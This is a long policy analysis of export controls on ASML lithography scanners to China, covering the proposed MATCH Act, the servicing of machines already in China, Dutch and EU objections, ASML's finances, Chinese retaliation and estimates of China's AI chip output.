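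Solar equipment is a better comparison because it too arrived as finished machines, and it shows that established foreign suppliers do not always keep Chinese firms out. Chinese makers of etching machines also advanced while American firms were still allowed to sell theirs in China. Chinese lithography made less progress under the same open trade. By 2023 the only Chinese scanner maker had nothing finer than a 90-nanometre machine, and CSIS still calls lithography China's most stubborn bottleneck. The anonymous engineer thinks that Beijing has wrongly treated scanners like the other chipmaking tools it has copied, and that its failures go back nearly two decades.

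Open trade alone does little to determine whether Chinese firms overtake foreign suppliers, since they did so in simpler machines but failed in the hardest ones. Allen does not claim that controls would have stopped the rise of Chinese solar cells or cars, but his examples weaken ASML's more general claim that selling to China preserves a technological gap.

### Submarines

Critics of the controls say that sales to China pay for American research and give China less reason to invest in rivals. Allen replies that, by the same reasoning, selling China unlimited nuclear submarines would widen America's lead in submarines, which nobody believes. China would study and copy the submarines, and that would matter far more than the extra revenue for American shipbuilders.

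The comparison fits the Chinese state better than it fits chip factories, which have to sell what they make. The Chinese navy could order American boats for its fleet and Chinese boats to keep its shipyards busy, without needing a profit on either. For years the shipyards could count on the navy's orders, but SMEE had no such assurance from chipmakers.

That difference is shrinking. Beijing's unpublished rule that half of new equipment must be Chinese makes chip factories behave a little more like a navy, although it hardly affects scanner purchases. Chinese toolmakers gain little from studying one more ASML scanner of a type that China already has in the hundreds, so any danger from reverse engineering came mostly with the first few machines.

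Allen's comparison also depends on the sale itself being the threat. That is true of a submarine, which is dangerous as soon as the navy has it, but the threat from an immersion scanner depends on what the factory prints. The same scanner model that is harmless in a factory making chips for cars can also print AI processors.

### The chips made in the meantime

Fedasiuk and Torres, at the American Enterprise Institute, argue that Chinese chipmakers are already using older ASML machines to make AI processors. The chipmakers bought the scanners legally, upgraded them and used multi-patterning to make chips close to the frontier. By their estimate, the roughly 90 immersion scanners China bought in 2024 alone could handle several million 7-nanometre-class wafers, far more than Huawei needed for the 800,000 AI accelerators it reportedly shipped in 2025. Most of those accelerators used a stock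 of chips TSMC made before American sanctions took effect. As Huawei uses up that stock, it will depend more on SMIC, and therefore on ASML's scanners.

Their remedy is nearly the opposite of ASML's. They want governments to control scanners by measurable performance, such as overlay and aperture, and to refuse by default any sale of an advanced scanner to China. They say the current rules rely too much on what buyers declare, and a factory can buy a scanner for ordinary chips and then use it to make AI processors.

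This is the main drawback of the dependence strategy. The anonymous engineer responds that old scanners lose value. Chips made on them will fall behind as the rest of the world improves, so "time is Washington's friend".

Suppose the best AI chip doubles in performance every two years while SMIC's chips don't improve. After six years, SMIC would need eight of its chips to match one of the best. China can offset this large disadvantage by making more chips, and each additional scanner helps. Obsolescence therefore protects the American lead only if something also limits how many scanners China buys. The engineer seems to accept this, having promised in the essay a separate plan to restrict China's output of advanced chips without banning the scanners.

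The effects of selling and of banning sales are also hard to undo. If a government decides that selling was a mistake, it can ban sales next year, but it cannot take back the scanners already in China. Lifting a ban would not eliminate a Chinese immersion scanner that had already passed its trials in several factories.

### Would Chinese factories keep buying from ASML?

Which side is right depends largely on what Chinese factories would buy if they could choose freely and expected that freedom to last. If they would stay with ASML, each sale takes a customer from a Chinese toolmaker, and a ban would give that customer back. If they would switch to domestic scanners as soon as they could, selling to them increases China's chip output without delaying its toolmakers.

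Chinese factories have mostly preferred foreign scanners when they could get them, and ASML's record sales to China after 2022 are consistent with that. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Fouquet told investors in October that Chinese demand remained strong and that new factories should support it in 2027 and beyond. But factories also buy early when they fear a ban, so strong sales cannot show what they would do without that fear. YMTC began replacing American tools before any serious control applied to it. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it, which suggests that renewed access might not restore the old buying habits.

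Dry scanners offer a cleaner test of whether continued sales keep Chinese toolmakers out. ASML needs no Dutch licence to sell the machines themselves, the MATCH Act targets immersion scanners, and SMEE sells a Chinese alternative, so Chinese factories can choose between suppliers about as freely as they ever will. If they began buying SMEE's machines in large numbers while ASML's were readily available, that would be strong evidence that continued sales do not keep Chinese toolmakers out. SMEE told visitors in November that its scanners for chip factories were entering volume production, but it has not named a factory that has chosen them over ASML's.

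## Cutting off service for machines already in China

If new sales were banned, China would still have the scanners it already owns, which ASML maintains. The MATCH Act would let Washington restrict that maintenance too. Supporters expect the scanners to wear out within a few years without ASML, while opponents expect Chinese firms to keep many of them running and learn from the machines how to build their own. Cutting off service would probably damage China's most advanced production first, but it might take years to reduce the output of AI chips, which needs only a small part of the fleet.

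### What servicing involves

A scanner runs around the clock, and its parts wear out. The laser uses up the gas that produces its light, and the table that holds the wafer slowly loses its flatness. Small shifts in temperature and alignment also add up, so engineers have to recalibrate the machine to keep its overlay within a nanometre or two.

ASML keeps full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate the scanners and replace parts, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute write that the machines also need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site.

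ASML also supplies software, and the scanners produce data about their own condition. The anonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein writes that ASML uses this data to improve its designs, but that even the factories running the scanners cannot see it. A factory can therefore run a scanner without being able to diagnose all its faults.

A scanner that lost this support would probably degrade before it stopped working. Its overlay would drift first, then its output would fall as the laser weakened, and it would stop when a part failed that the factory could not replace. Multi-patterning needs the best overlay, so an unserviced scanner could become useless for 7-nanometre chips but still print older chips well enough.

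### How many machines China has

Two widely used figures for ASML's fleet in China are about 350 immersion scanners and about 1,400 machines of all kinds, most of which cannot print 7-nanometre chips. By these figures, about a quarter of the fleet is immersion scanners. That is plausible, because immersion scanners were about a third of the DUV machines ASML shipped worldwide in 2024 (129 of 374), and older fleets contain more dry machines.

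The estimate of 350 scanners comes from the anonymous engineer, who values them at more than $25 billion, or about $70 million each. Fedasiuk and Torres give a similar price, $5–7 billion for the roughly 90 scanners China bought in 2024, and put the fleet at "several hundred".

The engineer's figure of 350 looks low, if anything. If immersion scanners made up the same share of ASML's Chinese sales in 2023 and 2025 as in 2024, Chinese buyers took about 65 in 2023 and 80 in 2025. That would bring the three-year total to about 235, not counting machines bought before 2023 or in 2026. The engineer may have left out machines still in storage or in foreign-owned factories.

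This also means most of the fleet is less than four years old, which should help it keep running for a period without ASML's support. Being new doesn't help machines in storage, because a factory normally needs ASML to install them.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026. Pete Ricketts, also a Republican, introduced a Senate version on 13 April with one Republican and two Democratic colleagues. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) are mostly the same.

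Both cover some etching and deposition tools and every immersion DUV scanner, including the older models that the Dutch government still licenses case by case. Both define servicing broadly, to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote advice.

The bills would require a licence for sales and service to China, which officials would normally refuse. Existing factories in China that foreign companies own and operate would be exempt. The strictest rules cover Chinese factories that make advanced chips and every plant belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, YMTC or the memory maker CXMT. Senate Democrats describe the effect on these five companies as "cutting off all foreign exports, servicing, and technical support".

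The timetable starts when the bill becomes law:

- Within 60 days, the Commerce and State departments list the machines and factories that the law covers.
- Within 150 days, allied governments are to adopt equivalent controls.
- The departments can extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is already taking verifiable steps.
- If an ally still has not complied, the Commerce Department imposes the controls itself.

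The unilateral step relies on a broad claim of jurisdiction. A foreign machine would fall under American law if it contained any controlled American content, or even a chip that officials presume was made with American technology. If ASML defied the new rule, the United States could fine it, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology, including the lasers from its subsidiary Cymer, according to ChinaTalk. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet.

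The Senate bill also contains a much stricter foreign availability test for equipment it does not list by name. A Chinese tool would end controls on such equipment only if Chinese makers could meet 75% of demand from China and the other countries of concern, and if chipmakers elsewhere would be as willing to use it as the market leader's. BIS's older test requires only comparable quality and enough supply for China's military needs. The bill lists immersion scanners by name, so a successful Chinese scanner would not free ASML to sell its own.

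The two bills differ in how they treat allies. The Senate version calls for positive incentives and requires officials to certify that they have exhausted diplomacy before they act alone. The House bill, as Baumgartner introduced it, expires after five years.

A larger difference between the House and Senate bills appeared within two weeks. Freifeld of Reuters reported on 16 April that Baumgartner was offering a scaled-back substitute after complaints from the industry. It would still bar immersion scanners from all of China. Servicing machines at the covered factories would still require a licence, but officials would no longer have to refuse the application. ChinaTalk calls the House and Senate versions identical in substance, which was roughly true of the original bills but not after this change.

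| Version | Sales of immersion scanners to China | Service |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, 2 April | Barred | Licence, normally refused |
| Senate bill, 13 April | Barred | Licence, normally refused |
| House substitute, 16 April | Barred | Licence, no policy of refusal |
| Defence bill, as reported on 4 December | Restricted | Licence, no outright ban |

The committee approved the substitute by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, with one further amendment from Baumgartner, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

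*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that senators were preparing to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. That improved the MATCH Act's chances of becoming law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers then had to agree on a single text.

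According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), Politico reported on 3 December that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip measures for the first time. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) adds that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed, and that negotiators had softened the rules on service so that ASML would need American permission. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal also reports that Congress would publish the final text within days. Until it does, the licence requirement for service is known only secondhand. The full House and Senate still have to vote on the agreed text.

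### How quickly would the fleet decay?

Supporters of a cut-off argue that ASML's servicing keeps the machines usable. Fedasiuk and Torres warn that with continued service the existing fleet could run indefinitely, which would undermine every other restriction. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) says that ending service could make Huawei's fleet obsolete "within a few years". According to ChinaTalk, some experts expect that the tools would be inoperable within a year without service.

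But ASML recruits its field engineers for China locally, and toolmakers often use subcontractors, which would usually be Chinese firms. ChinaTalk expects these people to stay and do the same work for the factories at higher pay. Engineers come from the Netherlands for some specialised jobs, which would be harder to cover.

Without ASML's service, Chinese chipmakers would find parts harder to replace than service engineers. Unauthorised vendors already sell parts for many kinds of chipmaking tools, and RSLaser, the Huawei-backed firm, might supply replacement lasers. The bills' wording also leaves some doubt about whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers. Nobody in China is known to make a replacement for a Zeiss lens, though a lens should need replacing far less often than a laser.

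Chinese factories have also had time to stock up on parts, because they have known about the bill since April 2026. If the president signed it at the end of December, the allies' deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or at the end of August with the extension. There are no public figures for spare parts stocks in China, but factories that bought scanners ahead of earlier controls have good reason to do the same with parts. Under the bills, officials who want the extension must report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

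The best available precedent is the American withdrawal. Since October 2022, Washington has barred toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing equipment in China's advanced factories. Four years later, the loss of American service has not stopped SMIC from making 7-nanometre chips or YMTC from planning a fourth factory, but neither company has published how many of its American machines still work or what it costs to maintain them.

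The precedent is imperfect for lithography. Tokyo Electron and Chinese toolmakers could replace some of the American etching and deposition machines, but SMIC has no comparable replacement for an ASML scanner.

The effect on AI chips also depends on how many scanners China needs to make them. If each 7-nanometre wafer needs 60 immersion passes, and a scanner manages half of the 2.4 million passes a year that Fedasiuk and Torres give as its theoretical limit, one scanner could process 20,000 wafers a year and thirty could process 600,000. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, the chips that go into its AI processors. Even with only ten good dies per wafer, that would take 160,000 wafers, which eight scanners could process in a year.

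The table starts from 350 scanners and shows how many would remain if a fixed share broke down beyond repair every year. The loss rates are invented because no one has published real ones.

| Lost each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Falls below 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 315 | 255 | 207 | Year 24 |
| 30% | 245 | 120 | 59 | Year 7 |
| 60% | 140 | 22 | 4 | Year 3 |

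On these assumptions, a cut-off would have to disable more than nine-tenths of the fleet before it limited China's AI chip production. The table overstates China's capacity by treating every surviving scanner as accurate enough for multi-patterning and easy to move to the factory that needs it. It also understates that capacity by ignoring that a factory can repair scanners with parts from broken ones.

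Broken scanners would hurt China's other chipmaking long before that. At a loss of 30%, Chinese factories would be 105 scanners short after one year, while Aishengna, the state-owned scanner maker, plans to build about twenty in 2027. The shortage would reduce production of memory and of the ordinary chips used in cars and appliances, unless Beijing chose to protect those at the expense of AI.

### What Chinese firms could learn from the machines

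@lithos_graphein thinks a service ban would be an "irreversible catastrophe" for Washington, because Aishengna could then take over the maintenance of 350 scanners, dismantle them part by part and read their data. The engineer thinks the data would be more valuable than the hardware, because it would reveal how ASML improves its machines.

Chinese engineers are already taking ASML scanners apart, as the Shenzhen EUV project shows. But a factory currently has good reason not to allow it, because a working scanner earns money and ASML's staff would probably notice if one went missing. If service were cut off, a scanner that broke down and could not be repaired would be worth more dismantled than intact.

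The data could matter because rare faults show up often only across large numbers of machines. If a fault occurs once in every ten years that a scanner runs, a company with five scanners will see it about once every two years, while a company that looks after 350 will see it about 35 times a year. Chinese scanner makers have had little of this experience.

It is less clear that China could use the fault data. The data may be hard to extract from ASML's software, and it would describe ASML's design, which has two wafer stages, while the Chinese immersion scanner reportedly has one. The people who know how to turn fault records into a better machine are in the Netherlands. Scanners that broke down soon after ASML left would also produce little data, so the worst outcome for Washington would be for Chinese repairers to keep the fleet running.

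Two other benefits to Chinese toolmakers seem more certain. First, repair work would give them an easier way into lithography. A new firm has trouble selling a whole scanner, but it could sell a laser or a seal for a broken ASML machine, learn from how the part performs and move on to harder ones. Second, Chinese makers of lasers and optics would gain customers who could not buy from ASML.

Scanners disabled by a service ban would also leave behind Zeiss lenses like those that Yuliangsheng's machine reportedly uses. If a ban disabled a hundred scanners in a year, the salvaged lenses could relieve the shortage of optics that now holds back Chinese-made scanners, though they would still need to suit the Chinese design.

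Chiu argues the opposite, that allied servicing already helps China develop its own scanners. One way it could do so is by teaching ASML's local engineers how the machines behave, since Chinese rivals can then recruit them. A ban would stop that training, but engineers who had already received it would be free to join those rivals.

### What a licence would keep

Under a licence requirement, officials could approve service for a plant that makes car chips and refuse it for SMIC's advanced lines. If they refused it for a hypothetical 40 scanners, Chinese repairers would have those 40 machines to learn from, and ASML would still service the other 310. But SMIC could try to move its advanced work to scanners that still had service, or take parts from them.

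ASML's engineers would also stay in many of the factories. A government could make approval depend on what they report, such as a scanner that has moved or one running far more passes per wafer than its declared product needs. It could allow repairs but forbid work that improves overlay. A complete ban would deprive Washington of the engineers as a source of information.

Licences also let a government keep the threat of ending service, which has force only while ASML is providing it. A government can move from licences to a ban in a few months, but if it later let ASML return, Chinese firms would keep what they had learned in the meantime.

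The drawback of licensing is that it does much less than a ban to reduce China's chip output. If officials approve most applications, the machines keep running, which is what Fedasiuk and Torres want to prevent. Slow licensing could also have some of the effects of a ban without anyone having decided on one, as American satellite makers found. If permission to replace a part takes six weeks, the scanner is out of production for that time. Factories that cannot count on approval have good reason to train their own repairers now.

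The original bills would require future presidents to refuse service, but the reported compromise leaves the choice to the Commerce Department, so its effect would depend largely on the administration in office. The Trump administration has approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China and has made no substantive addition to the equipment controls since it took office. It could approve nearly every application for service, or offer approvals to Beijing in a trade negotiation, and a later administration could refuse every application under the same law.

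## Dutch consent and ASML's income

American power over ASML's sales could weaken even without any progress in China. It depends on Dutch licences and on the American parts in ASML's machines, so the Dutch government could stop cooperating, or ASML could try to replace the parts. ASML could also lose some of its technical lead if lower income led it to cut research. As of December 2026, Dutch opposition to new restrictions is strong, but it does not extend to the existing ones. The financial risk looks small, because ASML earns far more than it spends on research.

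### What the Dutch government objects to

The Dutch government agrees with Washington that exports of advanced chipmaking technology need controls. In written answers of 15 June, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that national security is the decisive consideration. But the government opposes extraterritorial rules, which one country applies to conduct in another. The MATCH Act would apply American rules to Dutch exports if the Netherlands did not adopt similar ones.

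According to a letter in the papers of the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2022), Dutch officials weigh each licence for chip technology against three aims that the cabinet adopted in December 2020: preventing undesirable uses, such as military ones; avoiding undesirable strategic dependence; and preserving Dutch technological leadership and Western standards. The letter adds that this weighing may change over time.

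The third aim would give The Hague a reason to loosen a control if it concluded that the control was helping China build a rival to ASML. Many Dutch MPs already seem to think the proposed American MATCH Act would do this. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that parliament warned Congress that further curbs could undermine the technological advantage Washington wants to protect. But Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026) reports that MPs asked Congress not to pass the bill "in this form", which leaves room for a milder one.

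Sjoerdsma was blunter in a debate on 26 November. He said the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions go "far, far too far", as Quell reports. He also complained that the United States still allows sales of some advanced AI chips to China while demanding tighter controls from its allies. Ma (2026) reports in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* that he is working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill, and that if it passes, the government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will work with the EU to limit the damage, possibly through countermeasures. The article appeared in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times and draws on Western news agencies.

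Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Several ministers raised the matter with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany has its own stake because two of its companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, are among ASML's most important suppliers. On 4 December Prime Minister Jetten said the cabinet would follow parliament in writing to Congress, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

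### What Dutch resistance could change

The Dutch government has objected to US demands before and then agreed to them, as it did with the EUV licence in 2019 and the most advanced immersion scanners in 2023. When it took over licensing of the older immersion scanners from the US in 2024, it could again decide on those licences, but it also became responsible for a control that the US had wanted.

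The MATCH Act would give the Dutch a similar choice on harsher terms. Chinese factories would lose access to immersion scanners under Dutch law if the Dutch adopted the American limits, or under American law if they refused and ASML obeyed it. ASML very probably would, because its customers Intel and Micron are American, and two others, TSMC and Samsung, have factories in the United States. Dutch resistance could therefore delay or soften the new limits but would have trouble preventing them.

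The request for non-enforcement has a better chance. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, cites a senior European official who says the White House calls the bill an initiative of Congress when the EU complains. The administration may therefore be willing to apply the law leniently, and the reported compromise on service leaves the licences to its Commerce Department. However, a promise of leniency would not bind the next administration.

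The European countermeasures are vaguer. In June Sjoerdsma wrote that EU law offers several ways to soften the effect of other countries' extraterritorial rules, but he declined to speculate about using any of them. One obvious candidate is the EU's blocking statute of 1996, which forbids European companies to comply with foreign laws that the EU lists. When the EU used it against American sanctions on Iran in 2018, most large European companies left Iran anyway, because they had more to lose in the United States. ASML would be in the same position, and obeying Washington would then be illegal at home. The other obvious candidate is the anti-coercion instrument, in force since 2023, which puts pressure on the other government through tariffs or limits on access to the European market. It would spare ASML the legal conflict but could start a wider trade dispute.

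If Washington imposed a law against Dutch wishes, it would still lose some Dutch cooperation. Dutch officials review the licence applications, and Dutch customs officers check the shipments. Dutch authorities also decide how hard to look for scanners that reach forbidden factories through middlemen. The United States would need the same cooperation for the next technology it wanted to restrict.

There is no sign that the Netherlands would go further and sell EUV machines to China, although relations have warmed a little. In late November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, visited Beijing, where the two governments reaffirmed their dialogue on export controls.

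### Could ASML do without American parts?

The Commerce Department's 2019 audit found that American parts made up no more than 25% of an EUV machine's value, or at most $37.5 million of a $150 million machine. But those parts include the light source, and no other company sells an EUV light source for production.

Moving Cymer's work to Europe would not free ASML from American rules, which cover American technology as well as American parts. ASML would need a light source developed independently of the Californian designs. Trumpf in Germany already makes the laser that strikes the tin, so a European team would have a head start over China's. It would still have to reproduce the rest of the source, including the part that fires the tin droplets and the mirror that collects the light, which would probably take many years. TSMC, Samsung and Intel would then have to qualify the new source, though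 they would have no reason to want it.

The effort would also not bring ASML any EUV sales in China, because the Dutch government does not license EUV machines for export there. A machine without American technology would have a commercial purpose only in immersion DUV, where the light source is easier to replace because Gigaphoton in Japan makes the same kind of laser. But the MATCH Act would put the same pressure on Japan.

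The ordinary chips that control a scanner's motors and sensors are harder to replace, and under the bill a single chip presumed to be made with American technology brings the whole machine under American law. Almost every chip factory uses some machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA. Chinese factories such as YMTC's have worked hardest to remove American equipment, but it would be strange for ASML to buy its chips there to escape American jurisdiction.

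ASML has little to gain from designing out American content, at least while its business outside China is this strong. European satellite makers tried this and never fully rid their "ITAR-free" satellites of American parts, even though they had customers who wanted such a product. ASML's largest customers do not want the equivalent, and Washington could still fine a company that used no American parts or bar it from the American market.

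### Does lost income mean less research?

Critics of the controls often argue that Chinese sales pay for research, so losing them would narrow the West's technical lead. Readers can check each step of that argument against ASML's accounts.

ASML spent about €2 billion on research and development in 2019, when it lost the chance to sell EUV machines to China. In 2025 it spent about €4.7 billion, roughly 14% of its €32.7 billion in sales. This increase is limited evidence that export controls leave ASML's research budget unharmed, because Chinese factories helped pay for it by buying more than €23 billion of older ASML machines between 2023 and 2025.

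In the third quarter of 2026, ASML made a net profit of €5 billion on record sales of €11.7 billion. That profit, which already excludes research spending, was more than ASML spent on research in all of 2025.

JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act would make ASML's 2028 revenue about 10% lower than now expected, according to Nieuws.nl's *Analisten* (2026). Pascoe reports that, in the worst case, ASML would lose up to half of its revenue from servicing existing immersion scanners. CFi.CN's *摩根大通警示：Match Act或致ASML2028营收降10%* (2026) adds that demand for ASML's simpler machines could fall by about a third. JPMorgan still advises investors to buy ASML's shares.

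There are two ways ASML could absorb a 10% loss:

- It could keep its research budget and accept lower profits. JPMorgan seems to expect something like this, because it has earnings per share falling by about 12%, more than revenue, which suggests that some costs would not shrink with sales.
- It could keep research at a fixed share of sales. The budget would then also be 10% smaller than planned, or about €0.5 billion at the 2025 level.

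Even a 10% cut to ASML's 2026 sales would be a modest setback. ASML expects its sales to grow from €32.7 billion in 2025 to €44–45 billion in 2026, and the cut would cancel a little over a third of that growth.

Losing all Chinese sales, about 20% of revenue this year, would hurt more, but ASML would not necessarily lose that much. News reports describe its order book as nearly full through 2028, and its managers expect demand to exceed supply until then. ASML could often sell a scanner barred from China to a customer already waiting for one. Service income is harder to replace, because ASML cannot sell the maintenance of a machine in Shanghai to anyone else. According to IO+, the service revenue usually said to be at risk is $1–1.5 billion a year. ASML's worldwide income from service and upgrades was €3.3 billion in the third quarter alone.

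Roger Dassen's remark in July 2024 that ASML forecasts world demand for wafers, whichever country makes them, supports the same conclusion. If Chinese factories made fewer chips, factories elsewhere would make more and need more machines. Those sales are unlikely to replace all the lost Chinese ones, because China builds some factories for self-reliance, including ones that duplicate capacity abroad. Suppose 30 scanners in China do work that 20 would do in better-run factories elsewhere. A ban would then lose ASML ten sales, a third of its Chinese business. A Chinese toolmaker could also take some of the 30 orders, which worries ASML most.

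ASML might lose this income even without a ban. According to IO+, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, argued in the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that China is bound to use the scanners to develop its own toolmakers, which will eventually displace ASML. If he is right, a ban would cost ASML only the sales it would have made before then.

ASML also has other sources of research money. In 2012, when EUV was behind schedule, Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to put about €1.4 billion into its research over five years and bought shares in the company. They depend on ASML even more now, and would have good reason to help again if it ran short of research money. The claim about lost research may be truer of smaller suppliers, which have less profit to absorb a loss. Zeiss has warned that the American measures would disproportionately burden European high-tech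 companies, and ASML's lead depends on Zeiss's mirrors as much as on the work of ASML's own engineers.

### Chinese retaliation

Beijing can also retaliate against the Netherlands for cooperating on export controls, mainly by restricting supplies of raw materials, especially rare earths, whose refining China dominates. A scanner needs rare earths for the strong magnets in the motors that move the wafer.

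| Date | What came before | Chinese measure |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The Dutch order on immersion scanners, days earlier | Export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optics |
| December 2024 | New American chip rules, a day earlier | Ban on sales of both metals to the United States |
| April 2025 | American tariffs | Export licences for seven rare earths |
| October 2025 | Wider American blacklisting of Chinese firms | Rare-earth rules that reached goods made abroad; suspended in November 2025 |
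| October 2025 | Dutch seizure of control over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker | Block on exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant |
| 2026 | American sanctions and the MATCH Act | Decrees against companies that carry out foreign extraterritorial rules |

These measures have done ASML little visible harm. It raised its sales forecast during 2026 and reported a record quarter. ASML ships only a few hundred lithography machines a year, so it needs far fewer magnets than a carmaker and can stockpile them more easily. Its suppliers may be more exposed, and a shortage at one small firm could delay a machine.

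The Nexperia case is the most worrying for the Dutch government because it showed that China could hurt Dutch and German interests without acting against ASML. The plant packaged cheap, simple chips, but European carmakers warned of production stoppages within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025.

The 2026 decrees target companies in ASML's position more directly. According to Sjoerdsma's June answers, one of them lets China take countermeasures against foreign extraterritorial laws and provides for a list of organisations and people who help to carry out those laws. IO+ reports heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If Washington refused ASML a licence to repair a scanner that ASML had contracted to maintain, the company would have to break either American or Chinese law. An MP asked Sjoerdsma whether a service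 ban could lead to claims for breach of contract, but he did not address this in his reply.

Chinese officials have been careful with ASML so far. In April the commerce ministry threatened only unspecified "necessary measures" if the MATCH Act became law. China's factories still depend on ASML for new scanners, spare parts and engineers, so a shortage of magnets in Veldhoven would delay deliveries to them. A full ban on sales and service would remove that reason for restraint, while the licensing compromise would preserve it as long as officials in Washington approved enough applications.

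## How much AI computing power the lever still controls

The critics' fifth premise is that a Chinese rival to ASML will arrive soon enough for the loss to outweigh the benefits of denial in the meantime. Those benefits are large if we count the export controls as a whole, because China makes only a few percent as much AI computing power as American companies do. But the lithography controls explain only part of that gap. Chinese factories already own enough immersion scanners to print many more AI processors than Huawei sells, and Huawei's main shortage in 2026 is memory.

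### China's share of AI chip output

Analysts often measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, each much more powerful than an Ascend. Epoch AI therefore puts Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and would be 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

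Other estimates are lower. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million from the United States, according to the Hudson Institute. That is 1–2% of the US total. Fedasiuk and Torres, at the American Enterprise Institute, also arrive at 1–2%, but they compare China's capacity with that of the whole US-led chip industry. One B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the Institute for Progress's range is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Outside estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of two to six, but all put China far behind.

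These figures mostly leave out Huawei's Chinese competitors, such as Cambricon. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese firms make. On that assumption, China's total would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, just under 5% of Nvidia's. China's share of world output would be even smaller, because Google and others also have their own AI chips.

China has more AI computing power than it has produced. About 10% of the amount added worldwide since 2022 has gone there and 72% to the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. By the end of 2025, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total, though estimates of the smuggled amount range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. Keeping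 scanners out of China does not stop these chips from reaching it, because factories elsewhere make them.

The largest Chinese data centres are also small by American standards. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of rooftop cooling equipment at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and from that how many chips they could run. The estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. By Epoch AI's estimate of its output, Nvidia makes 81,000 H100-equivalents in a little over a day. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Epoch AI also found that the size of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months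 since August 2024.

### Stockpiles, memory and yield

An AI processor combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly. Huawei has relied on foreign supplies of both. In 2024 it built up its stock of TSMC dies by using a shell company to get around American controls and buy about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers. Chinese firms also stockpiled some 13 million HBM stacks before American controls on memory took effect.

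Epoch AI worked out Huawei's 2026 output from the memory available for each type of processor:

| Processor | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese firms can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100 and the 950 about half, so roughly two-fifths of this computing power depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028, no matter how many logic dies SMIC could make. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), from a Central European think tank, also identifies memory and lithography as China's hardest bottlenecks.

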